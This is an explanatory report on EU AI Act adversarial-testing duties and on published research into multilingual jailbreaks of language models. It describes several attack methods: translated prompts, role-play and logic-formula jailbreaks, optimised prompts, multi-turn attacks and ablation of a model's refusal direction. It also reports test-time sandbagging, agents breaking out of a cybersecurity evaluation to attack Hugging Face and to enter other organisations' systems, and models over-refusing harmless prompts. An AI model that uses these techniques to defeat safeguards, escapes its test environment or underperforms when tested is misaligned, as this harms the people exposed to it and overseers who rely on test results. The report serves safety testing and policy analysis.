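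EN 304 223 adds no testing duty under the AI Act. ETSI published it in December 2025. Ten months later, the Commission cited its first standard for the Act, EN 18286, so following ETSI's baseline brings no presumption of conformity. A contract can still require a provider to follow it, for example if a town council makes it a condition of a tender.

Neither account of EN 304 223 mentions a required attack test, a pass mark or a set of languages. That may partly change, because techUK reports that ETSI is developing a separate specification, TS 104 216, for assessing conformity with the baseline. Meanwhile, the baseline's main use for a provider is broader than testing. It also addresses system integrators and operators, so the software company and the town could use it to divide the security work between them.

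## Testing duties for the most capable general-purpose models

The software company behind the housing assistant did not train the language model inside it. If that model is among the most capable on the market, its maker has a separate duty to test it. Under Article 55(1)(a), providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and reduce systemic risks. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, more than two years before Article 15 will apply to the assistant. Makers of models already on the market when the duty took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

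### Which models Article 55 covers

A general-purpose model can perform many tasks and serve as the core of many products. Under the Act, a risk is systemic if it stems from capabilities that match those of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the Union market and can spread at scale through products built on the model. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. This is a hundred times the 10²³ at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

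Georgetown University's CSET (2025) placed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above the higher threshold. CSET treats that threshold as the definition of a model with systemic risk, but under Article 51 it only creates a presumption. A provider can argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk category, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. According to the European Commission, the rules apply wherever the provider is established, and even if it offers the model for free. An open licence removes some documentation duties, but not for models with systemic risk.

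Many useful models are not classified as posing systemic risk. If a company builds an assistant on one of them, Article 55 does not require anyone to test the model adversarially, and the company has only the evidence that it collects itself or obtains by contract.

### What signatories of the Code promise to test

Article 55 does not set out a test procedure. The fullest description of one is in the Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list and announced in 2025 that it would not sign.

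The Commission considers the Code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, with less paperwork than other ways. CSET overstates the benefit of signing by calling it a "presumption of conformity", which applies to harmonised standards. The chapter's objectives include a warning that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", and the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, could still find a signatory in breach.

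The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) commits signatories to a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. Every assessment must cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of populations or important decision-makers. Providers must also assess any other systemic risks they identify.

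For each risk, testers have to find out what the model can do when safeguards don't hold it back. A model that refuses to explain an attack on a power grid may still be capable of explaining it, so testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They then give it tools and more computing time, adjust its prompts or train it further. This work, which the chapter calls "elicitation", has to match at least the skills of the people likely to misuse the model, as well as the way future products will use it. Testers also have to guard against sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability during a test.

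Testing the safeguards is a separate task. Measure 5.1 requires them to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks (further training that strips out the safety behaviour) as examples. Evaluators must consider how far the safeguards work as planned, how far people have already got round them, and how likely this is to change.

The more a release decision relies on a model's safeguards, the more thorough these tests must be. If a model would not help someone build a weapon or plan a cyberattack even without safeguards, its provider can release it after fairly light jailbreak testing, because a jailbreak would unlock nothing that the assessment counts as dangerous. The same model might still be very easy to talk into disclosing the contents of a neighbour's housing file. A company therefore cannot infer that a model resists jailbreaks well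 just because its supplier follows the Code.

The chapter sets no maximum attack success rate. Each provider defines its own risk tiers, mainly by what the model can do, and must leave a safety margin in case elicitation is weak or attackers defeat the safeguards. Fixing the tiers in advance makes it harder for a provider to adjust its tolerance when a release is due. CSET argues that it prevents this, but a provider can still update the document that contains the tiers if it records how and why in a changelog and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days.

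### Who does the testing

The evaluation teams must have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question. Examples of suitable qualifications are a relevant PhD, a published evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. Teams also need enough time and computing power, and access to the model's internals where appropriate. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most evaluations.

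Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators who do not depend on them financially or operationally. The two exemptions both leave a fair amount to the provider's judgement.

One exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, the new model must score no higher on light-weight benchmarks, and there must be no known difference that would materially raise the risk. The reference can be any model that was on the market before 10 July 2025, if the provider knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. So a series of exemptions could start from a model that no outsider had tested. Also, only known differences count, and a provider that never tested its safeguards in Maltese does not know whether the new model is worse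 in that language.

The other exemption applies when a provider searches early but still fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The chapter gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. A provider using this exemption must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office. It does not have to delay the release until a qualified evaluator is available.

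After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days. These rules are valuable for testing neglected languages, but models that qualify as similarly safe are exempt from them too.

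### Languages in the Code

The word "language" does not appear in the chapter's 40 pages. The nearest term is "modalities", and the chapter's examples are text, images, audio and video. A signatory could run every test in English without breaking any explicit rule.

A provider that tested only in English would have some trouble defending that choice. Elicitation has to match the abilities of likely attackers, and an attacker with a free translation tool can write in dozens of languages. If researchers have already published translated jailbreaks, a provider that leaves them out can hardly claim to use state-of-the-art methods, which the chapter defines as going beyond ordinary best practice. Testers also have to ensure external validity, meaning that results represent behaviour outside the test. One suggested way to show this is to document how the test environment differs from the real world,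 and an English-only test clearly differs from the real use of a model sold throughout the Union.

These arguments support testing the languages in which attacks are likely to succeed, which may not be the ones European customers use. A provider worried about cyberattacks might pick a language with little training data because refusals tend to fail there. It would have no particular reason to check Luxembourgish, even if many housing applicants write in it. The company's reason for testing Luxembourgish is its system's intended purpose under Article 9, and the chapter's testing duties do not depend on that purpose.

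### What the model's maker must pass on

Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model reaches the market, or up to 15 business days later if they send an interim version first. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, a description of how the testers ran and scored the tests, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. Signatories have to publish a summary only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticises how little outsiders will be able to see.

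The company that builds on the model gets a different and much thinner file. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that model providers must give documentation to the AI Office and to "downstream" providers, meaning those who integrate the model into their own systems. Article 53(1) sends the two groups to different annexes:

| Information about the model | AI Office | Company that builds on it |
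|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, use policy, formats, input length, licence | On request (Annex XI) | Yes (Annex XII) |
| Type and origin of the training and test data | On request, in more detail | Yes, where applicable |
| Evaluation results for a model with systemic risk | On request, and in a signatory's Model Report | Not listed |
| How the maker carried out adversarial testing | On request, and in a signatory's Model Report | Not listed |

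Annex XII is only a minimum, however. Under Article 53(1)(b), the documentation must also give system providers a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations" and enable them to comply with their own obligations under the Act. If a model tends to stop refusing harmful requests when they are written in Luxembourgish, that is a limitation, and a provider that has to meet Article 15 needs to know about it. Providers therefore seem to have a good argument for receiving at least a summary of results by language, where such results exist. Model makers have good grounds to refuse wider requests, because the same provision protects trade secrets and confidential business information, and a detailed list of successful jailbreaks would be dangerous if attackers obtained it.

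The written agreement under Article 25(4) is the more practical route. The company could ask for refusal results in its customers' languages, the exact model version tested, and advance notice of any replacement. It should also ask for permission to attack the model, because the supplier's terms of use may forbid attempts to defeat its safeguards. If the supplier suspends the tester's account halfway through a run, the test has no result. It is unclear how much of this a small software company can obtain from a very large supplier.

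A company that does not receive the documentation it is entitled to can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that a complaint does not establish liability but can give the Office grounds to open an inquiry. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has also set up a reporting channel for downstream providers.

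### Why the company still has to test its own system

Samwald and colleagues state in a recital that their chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". They still expect these providers to consider the software around a model, because it affects how well safeguards work. But no provider can test every product its customers will build.

The simplest reason a good result does not carry over is that the harms are different. The supplier may have tested for help with nerve agents, whereas the housing company has to worry about fraud-check criteria and other people's files. A customer who downloads the model or uses it through another interface may also lack safeguards that were included in the supplier's tests, such as an output filter that runs in the supplier's own chat product.

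Nor can the company work out its own result by combining the supplier's figure with the quality of its own filter. The harmful output reaches the user when the model complies and the filter then misses it, so

P(system fails) = P(model complies) × P(filter misses, given that the model complied).

In a hypothetical example, a model complies with 2% of attacks in French and the filter misses 10% of the resulting answers, so the system fails in 0.2% of attempts. In Luxembourgish, the model complies with 20% of attacks and the filter, which also learned from very little Luxembourgish, misses 60% of the resulting answers, so the system fails in 12% of attempts. Because the model and the filter are both weak in Luxembourgish, averaging each one's results across all languages would hide most of the problem.

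The company can reasonably cite the supplier's evidence for dangers that a housing assistant does little to increase, such as help with biological weapons. It can also use the supplier's findings to choose attacks. It has to test the complete assistant itself, checking whether it reveals the company's secrets or breaks its prohibitions in each language its users write, and whether it follows hidden instructions in uploaded documents. If the company fine-tunes the model on old housing cases, it should repeat all the refusal tests, since further training can unintentionally weaken safety behaviour. It should also repeat them all when the supplier replaces the model. When the filter is replaced, it should repeat at least the tests whose results depended on the old one.

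Signatories have a comparable duty to update the Model Report if, for example, changes in how products integrate the model materially undermine their reasons for accepting its risks. They must send the update to the AI Office, but the chapter does not require them to tell the customers.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests before the 29th. The Commission asked developers of the most advanced models about safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published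 summaries of their training data.

Model providers must answer the letters, even though their title, "Simple request for information", sounds optional. Under the European Commission's *Article 91* text, providers "shall supply the information requested", which can include the documentation they drew up under Articles 53 and 55. Those that ignore a request or answer it misleadingly can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

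Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the questions to Portuguese journalists in November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Act obliges the maker of a very capable model to use external experts to test it. Her reading is stricter than the text, since Article 55 does not mention external testers and Recital 114 refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. The firm commitment to outside evaluators comes from the Code, which is voluntary and has the two exemptions. If the Commission keeps to her reading, a provider that refused to sign the Code and tests only in-house could face the first real dispute about what Article 55(1)(a) means.

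On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, this time about accidents during testing. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models had broken out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. It also asked for information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The published accounts of the questions do not mention languages.

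These incidents show that meeting the testing duty well can create risk. Good elicitation means giving a capable model tools and few safeguards, which increases the damage a leak from the test environment can do. The Code does call for isolated environments and for extra security when evaluators get deeper access to a model.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers such incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions, and some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no case. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official responds that the rules do not apply during the test phase but begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission can also argue that Article 55(1)(b) covers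 systemic risks from the "development" of a model. This argument is reasonable, but Article 2(8) weakens it.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of early December, it had not found a breach or imposed a fine.

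So far the Commission has largely relied on what companies tell it. Virkkunen admitted the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about evaluation results.

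Some of that capacity is on its way. The AI Office has picked the consulting firm Capgemini to lead a consortium with Wavestone, another consultancy, and LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (November 2026). The consortium will model the risks of AI-assisted cyberattacks, develop evaluation tools and carry out technical assessments on demand. Because its work focuses on cyberattacks, its tools may not reveal much about whether a housing assistant protects confidential information in Luxembourgish. According to the European Commission, a separate lot in an AI Office tender covers the safety and security of AI agents.

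The Act does not require a powerful model to pass an audit before release, though ITPro suggests that the consortium's work could lead to such a requirement. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it has received is insufficient or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. A provider does not have to wait for that evaluation before releasing the model.

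## Experiments with jailbreaks in many languages

The applicant in Luxembourg who translates a refused question is using a method that researchers have measured since 2023. Their results range from almost no effect to success on most attempts. Much of this variation comes from differences in the models, the translations and the kind of attack, so a provider needs to know an experiment's setup before relying on its results.

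### The 2023 findings

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public dataset, into 12 languages. They sent the translations to the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 without using any other jailbreak technique. They then translated the answers back into English and labelled each one by hand as a bypass, a refusal or unclear.

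GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the instructions in English, but with 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. The rates were lower in languages with more training text, such as Bengali (13%) and Ukrainian (2%). In Italian, the only official EU language tested apart from English, the rate was 0.6%, slightly below the English rate.

The usually quoted figure from this experiment, 79%, is a combined rate. An instruction counts as a success if it worked in at least one of the four low-resource languages, so the attacker gets four attempts. If the four outcomes were independent, the separate rates would give 1 − (0.47 × 0.57 × 0.71 × 0.84), or 84%. The measured figure is close to that, so an instruction GPT-4 refused in Zulu still had nearly the usual chance of working in Scots Gaelic.

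Attacks succeeded less often in Hmong and Guarani than in Zulu, but GPT-4 was not safer in those languages. It refused only 5% of the Hmong instructions. Two thirds of its Hmong answers were unclear, often because it just identified the language or translated the text into English.

In the same month, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, which introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine languages. They sorted languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train most language models. Languages with more than 1% of the archive counted as high-resource, and those with less than 0.1% as low-resource. They used GPT-4 as the judge after its verdicts in a pilot agreed well with those of human labellers.

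| Average rate of unsafe answers to plain prompts | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Arabic, Korean, Thai | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | 14.9% | 10.2% |

Deng and colleagues then put a popular English role-play jailbreak before each translated prompt. With it, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 72% of the English prompts and to an average of 81% in the other nine languages. For GPT-4 the figures were 28% and 41%. Translation still helped the attacker, but the jailbreak accounted for most of the unsafe answers, and the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages largely disappeared. The researchers suspected that the malicious instruction dominates the model's decision, so the language has little effect.

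"Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models" calls the plain prompts "unintentional", because a person who writes in Bengali meets weaker safeguards without trying to defeat them. The distinction between these prompts and deliberate jailbreaks resembles the one between Article 15(4), which covers errors and faults, and Article 15(5), which covers attacks. But every prompt in MultiJail asks for something harmful, so the set doesn't measure how often a model goes wrong on an innocent question, such as an applicant asking why her neighbour's case went faster.

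### Why refusals fail in some languages

Yong and colleagues suggested "mismatched generalisation" as the explanation. A model learns its languages from an enormous amount of web text. Developers then teach it to refuse harmful requests in a much shorter stage, mostly in English, so it can help in Zulu without having learnt to refuse in Zulu. The three researchers could not test this because OpenAI had not published how it trained GPT-4, and they acknowledged that they had shown how the attack works but not why.

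Later researchers could look inside open models, whose internal values anyone can inspect. They collect a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) for many harmful and many harmless requests, average each group and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The result is a "refusal direction". To remove it, they subtract from each activation *h* the part that points along r:

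h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. A model that has lost this component mostly stops refusing.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) derived refusal directions from Chinese, German and Thai prompts. Removing any one of them made three models comply with roughly 90% or more of harmful requests in the other languages where they normally refuse. This is good evidence that a model uses one refusal mechanism across many languages, and that developers don't have to build refusal separately for each one.

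*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports limits to how far languages share a refusal direction, based on an experiment with English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Removing the English direction raised compliance to nearly 100% in all four languages, and removing the Belarusian direction worked almost as well. Removing the Bashkir or Tajik direction had no measurable effect in any language, including Bashkir and Tajik. Safety training had little effect in those two languages, so the model probably processed harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and subtracting the average for one type of request from the average for the other left mostly noise.

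Together the two experiments refine the 2023 explanation. The model has a refusal mechanism, but a harmful request in a neglected language may not trigger it. If so, safety training in a few dozen languages should also help in languages the developer left out, and there is now some evidence that it does.

### Plain requests and crafted attacks

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models in ten languages, including English, German and Spanish. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and two of Meta's Llama 3.1. The requests came from AdvBench and from HarmBench, a public benchmark with 200 standard harmful requests.

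Each model received every request as a direct translation, as a "logic" attack and as an optimised prompt. The logic attack rewrote the request as a formula in formal logic and presented it as an exercise in semantics. The optimised prompt added rules against refusing and a string of characters tuned to make a model agree. GPT-4o judged the answers in their original language, and native speakers checked 100 examples in each language except Swahili.

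Averaging the published HarmBench results over the six models gives these rates of unsafe answers:

| Languages | Plain request | Logic attack | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, German, Spanish, Chinese | 8% | 52% | 62% |
| Turkish, Arabic, Korean | 16% | 51% | 66% |
| Bengali, Swahili, Telugu | 28% | 37% | 64% |

The results for plain requests follow the 2023 pattern, but the logic attack reverses it and makes English the most vulnerable language. Atil and colleagues ranked the languages within each model and concluded that high-resource languages can be relatively more vulnerable to jailbreaks in general. The averages support this conclusion only for the logic attack. With the optimised prompt, the three language groups are nearly equal, although Telugu is still the safest language.

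Their proposed explanation is that a model understands an unusual request better in a language it knows well. One can write the chance of a harmful answer as a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(model understands) × P(it does not refuse) × P(it can write a useful answer)

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. Models understand a plain request in Telugu easily enough, so their weak refusals determine the result, but a logic formula with Telugu terms is hard to understand, and many attacks fail for that reason. Multiplying the factors also explains GPT-4's 2023 results in Hmong, where it rarely refused but also rarely gave useful answers. A low attack success rate in a small language can therefore be a sign of the model's poor ability in that language, which the next version may well improve.

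Unsafe-answer rates for a single model can differ greatly between languages, which the averages don't show. Under the optimised prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers to none of the 200 requests in English, 14.5% in Spanish, 30.5% in German and 45% in Chinese. For plain requests, its German rate had been lower than its English one. GPT-4o's rate under the optimised prompt was 15% in English, 30.5% in German and 7.5% in Spanish. A provider that ran this attack on Claude Sonnet 4 only in English would have found no unsafe answers. This is probably the best single argument for testing attacks in customers' languages, including major ones such as German, which has abundant training text.

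Atil and colleagues also tried two defences. Asking the model to check its own answer helped the stronger models a lot, cutting GPT-4o's unsafe answers to the logic attack by 94% in German and 67% in English. With the smaller Qwen model, it more than doubled the unsafe rate on English requests without a jailbreak, though from a low starting point. The other defence was a small classifier that blocks harmful answers. They trained it on one model's answers to requests without a jailbreak, and it recognised harmful answers to jailbreaks from all six models fairly reliably. On other models' answers to requests without a jailbreak, only a little over half of the answers it flagged were harmful. The languages it handled best and worst changed with its configuration, so a company that adds such a filter has to measure its performance in each language too.

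### Conversations and native speakers

The experiments described so far used single messages. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) compared these with "multi-turn" attacks, which spread a harmful aim over several messages that each look fairly innocent. The study tested seven commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu.

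For the single-message tests, Marx and Dunaiski translated MultiJail prompts with Google and kept only the 47 with the best translations. Only DeepSeek-V3 had a harmful-answer rate above 10% in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. They conclude that translating a prompt is no longer enough to get past the safeguards of current models. The difference between languages was not statistically significant (p = 0.089), but English had the lowest rate for every model, and a test with 47 prompts could easily miss a moderate effect.

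The conversations were far more effective. In English, success rates ran from 52.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% for GPT-4o-mini. Rates were similar in Afrikaans (60.0% to 78.2%), lower in Kiswahili (41.8% to 70.9%), and lowest in isiXhosa and isiZulu (21.8% to 58.2%). The 55 conversations came from a collection of 537 that human testers had already used successfully, so these rates do not estimate what an average attacker would achieve. The selection probably also favours English, because the attacks had already worked in that language.

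Marx and Dunaiski attribute the weaker results in isiXhosa and isiZulu to bad translations. They translated each prompt back into English, scored its similarity to the original, and found that the scores correlated strongly with success (r between 0.87 and 0.92). The models also produced more irrelevant or garbled answers in these two languages. Bad translations could explain those answers, but models that write the languages poorly could explain them equally well, and languages with little text tend to have both problems.

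To separate the two, they gave the conversations to native speakers, who corrected the first message and then continued in their own way for up to ten messages. Three models took part in this test, and the success rates were:

| Language | Automatic translation | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Kiswahili (one tester) | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
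| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

Marx and Dunaiski report an overall rise from 59.8% to 75.8%. The first figure is the simple average of the five languages, but the simple average of the second column is 72.1%, so the 75.8% presumably gives more weight to languages with more conversations. Using simple averages for both, the rise is about 12 points rather than 16. Their conclusion gives slightly different totals, 59.5% and 77.1%.

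The English results weaken the paper's claim that translation quality is the critical factor. The English testers had nothing to translate, but their success rate still rose by 15 points, more than in isiXhosa or isiZulu, because they adapted to the model's replies. Some of the improvement in the African languages must have the same cause, though the experiment's design makes it impossible to tell how much. The results more firmly support the conclusion that people who can adjust an attack do better than a fixed script.

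Testers' success rates also vary widely. One isiZulu tester succeeded in 29% of conversations and another in 79%. If a provider hires a single Maltese speaker for a week, the results may depend more on that person's skill at manipulation than on the system.

### All 24 official languages in one test

The attack experiments described so far each cover at most three official EU languages in their main tests. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested eight open models in 60 languages, including all 24 official EU languages, though the Portuguese is Brazilian.

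Any multilingual tester will find that well-behaved language models refuse to translate harmful requests. To get around this, one study removed the words that made each request harmful and left a labelled gap. A model translated the remaining harmless text, and the gap was then filled in the target language. This produced some 2,900 variants per language from 200 HarmBench requests. A second model checked the prompts, and a third judged the answers.

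The table shows the attack success rate for translated prompts on four of the models: Google's Gemma 4 (31B), Meta's Llama 3.3 (70B), Olmo 3.1 (32B) from the Allen Institute for AI, and the Swiss model Apertus (70B). Basque and Luxembourgish, in the last two rows, are not official EU languages.

| Language | Gemma 4 | Llama 3.3 | Olmo 3.1 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 4.5% | 6.1% | 11.9% | 19.9% |
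| Croatian | 4.5% | 2.2% | 14.4% | 21.5% |
| Czech | 5.0% | 1.7% | 11.5% | 12.4% |
| Danish | 3.6% | 1.0% | 11.4% | 7.3% |
| Dutch | 4.8% | 0.4% | 6.6% | 7.2% |
| English | 6.0% | 8.0% | 0.2% | 5.3% |
| Estonian | 7.6% | 2.5% | 20.4% | 12.7% |
| Finnish | 5.0% | 8.8% | 16.6% | 16.9% |
| French | 3.5% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| German | 2.9% | 1.3% | 3.9% | 8.8% |
| Greek | 3.0% | 10.2% | 24.4% | 10.0% |
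| Hungarian | 2.3% | 1.2% | 21.9% | 24.0% |
| Irish | 6.4% | 3.8% | 14.9% | 13.0% |
| Italian | 2.4% | 2.0% | 5.4% | 11.1% |
| Latvian | 4.9% | 3.4% | 23.8% | 11.5% |
| Lithuanian | 5.4% | 1.6% | 23.0% | 8.6% |
| Maltese | 5.4% | 2.9% | 17.0% | 14.1% |
| Polish | 2.7% | 6.0% | 12.5% | 19.5% |
| Portuguese | 3.7% | 2.9% | 4.0% | 13.4% |
| Romanian | 3.8% | 3.5% | 5.3% | 15.5% |
| Slovak | 3.8% | 3.2% | 16.0% | 16.6% |
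| Slovenian | 4.3% | 3.5% | 18.6% | 17.1% |
| Spanish | 3.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.0% |
| Swedish | 3.5% | 0.9% | 8.1% | 8.3% |
| Basque | 10.3% | 5.7% | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Luxembourgish | 4.1% | 4.5% | 15.4% | 11.3% |

Two other models rarely failed. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (27B) had a failure rate below 0.5% in every official EU language, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS (20B) exceeded 1% only in Irish and Maltese.

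No language is weak in every model. Hungarian is among the worst for Olmo and Apertus but among the best for Gemma and Llama. English is the safest language for Olmo but the third worst for Llama, after Finnish and Greek. The amount of text available in a language is also a poor guide to its risk. Olmo fails more often in Greek and Hungarian than in Irish or Maltese, which have far less text online. A provider therefore can't choose its test languages from a general list of risky ones.

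A model with a low rate can also refuse too many harmless prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues paired the harmful prompts with harmless ones in nearly the same words. GPT-OSS refused about 32% of the harmless prompts, which would frustrate housing applicants using it as an assistant. Llama refused 0.7% of them in English and 27.8% in Dutch, so its excellent Dutch result in the table comes partly from refusing too much. These percentages are probably somewhat too high, since human raters agreed that a supposedly harmless prompt was harmless in only 65% of cases.

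Small changes in wording had a large effect. Each translated frame had up to five fillings, and the share of frames that got a harmful answer from Olmo rose from 14% with only the first filling to 35% with all of them. Olmo had refused all 200 original English requests, but at least one variant of each request succeeded in some language and wording. Because each request was tried roughly 870 times, this result applies more to a patient attacker than to a typical one.

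The team also replaced general terms with local ones, such as the name of a local extremist group, to see whether models miss harms that are specific to a culture. On the HarmBench requests, this lowered the jailbreak success rate for five of seven models, perhaps because a named group makes the harm more obvious. It raised the rate for the small Apertus model, from 7.7% to 16.9% in German. When the wording was otherwise identical, local and general terms broke the models about equally often, but less than half of the requests that succeeded were common to both. A test set that is only translated will therefore miss some failures, even where localised prompts are no more effective on average.

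Finally, they used their data to train smaller models. The share of harmful answers fell from 10.3% to 1.4% for the 8B Apertus model and from 21.5% to 2.9% for a 7B Olmo model. The gains were nearly as large in the 16 languages missing from the training data, including Irish, Maltese and Luxembourgish, as one would expect if languages share a refusal mechanism. After training, Apertus did noticeably worse at school mathematics, and Olmo refused about 20% of harmless prompts, up from under 3%.

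### Why the results differ

Much of the gap between the 2023 results and current ones comes from the model tested. Yong and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 complied with 13.3% of the plain AdvBench instructions in Bengali. Atil and colleagues found that GPT-4o complied with 0.8% of the same instructions in Bengali and none in Swahili or Telugu. The improvement looks real, although the teams used different judges and developers may by now have trained their models on this public set. GPT-4o's higher compliance with HarmBench requests in Bengali, at 8%, points to such training.

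But it is smaller than Marx and Dunaiski suggest. They contrast their low single-message rates with a rate of 83.49% for Swahili, which they attribute to the ChatGPT test by Deng and colleagues. That figure almost certainly comes from prompts with an added English jailbreak, which Marx and Dunaiski did not use in their single-message test. For plain translated prompts, the three low-resource languages in the ChatGPT test averaged 14.92%, and Bengali alone had 28.25%, so the rate for Swahili was at most 16.5%.

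Newer models can also be unsafe. Qwen2.5 7B, which came out after GPT-4o, complied with 28% of the AdvBench instructions in Bengali and 51% in Telugu. Providers who build on a small open model can therefore have a system about as vulnerable to these jailbreaks as GPT-4 was in 2023. These experiments include no closed models from 2026, so they offer little evidence to providers who build on the newest ones.

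Translation can lower or raise the measured success rate of attacks. A garbled prompt usually gets a garbled answer, which most of these teams count as a failed attack, so a bad translation makes a system look safer. A competent speaker who rephrases a request may get past a refusal that a literal translation would trigger. Deng and colleagues used native translators, and the other teams relied mainly on software for their fixed prompts.

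The number of messages probably matters more than the language. Marx and Dunaiski tested the same seven models with single messages and multi-turn conversations, and the results differed by a factor of five or more in most cases, although the prompts also differed. The low rates that Neuwinger and colleagues found for Qwen3.5 apply only to single messages. Even with single messages, some models gave harmful answers more often when a jailbreak was added. A newer 8B version of Apertus gave harmful answers to 1.9% of translated prompts and to 24.6% of localised prompts wrapped in known jailbreaks. Qwen3.5 stayed below 0.1% in the same test.

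### What this covers for Europe

Every official EU language now has at least one published attack success rate, but the evidence behind most of them is thin. Native speakers translated the Italian prompts and checked the judge's verdicts in English, German and Spanish. One or two people per language rated the wording and labels of some of the prompts that Neuwinger and colleagues generated in Bulgarian, Croatian, English, French, German and Greek. The French and Greek prompts were rated least natural, so Olmo's 24.4% in Greek may partly reflect odd phrasing.

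For the other 16 official languages, from Czech to Swedish, these studies include no published human check of the prompts or the verdicts. None of the studies tested a multi-turn attack in any EU language except English. None covers European Portuguese, so the town with many Portuguese-speaking applicants has only a figure for Brazilian Portuguese. Neuwinger and colleagues also cite RefusEU, a 2026 project that found that English-only refusal training carries over unevenly to other languages.

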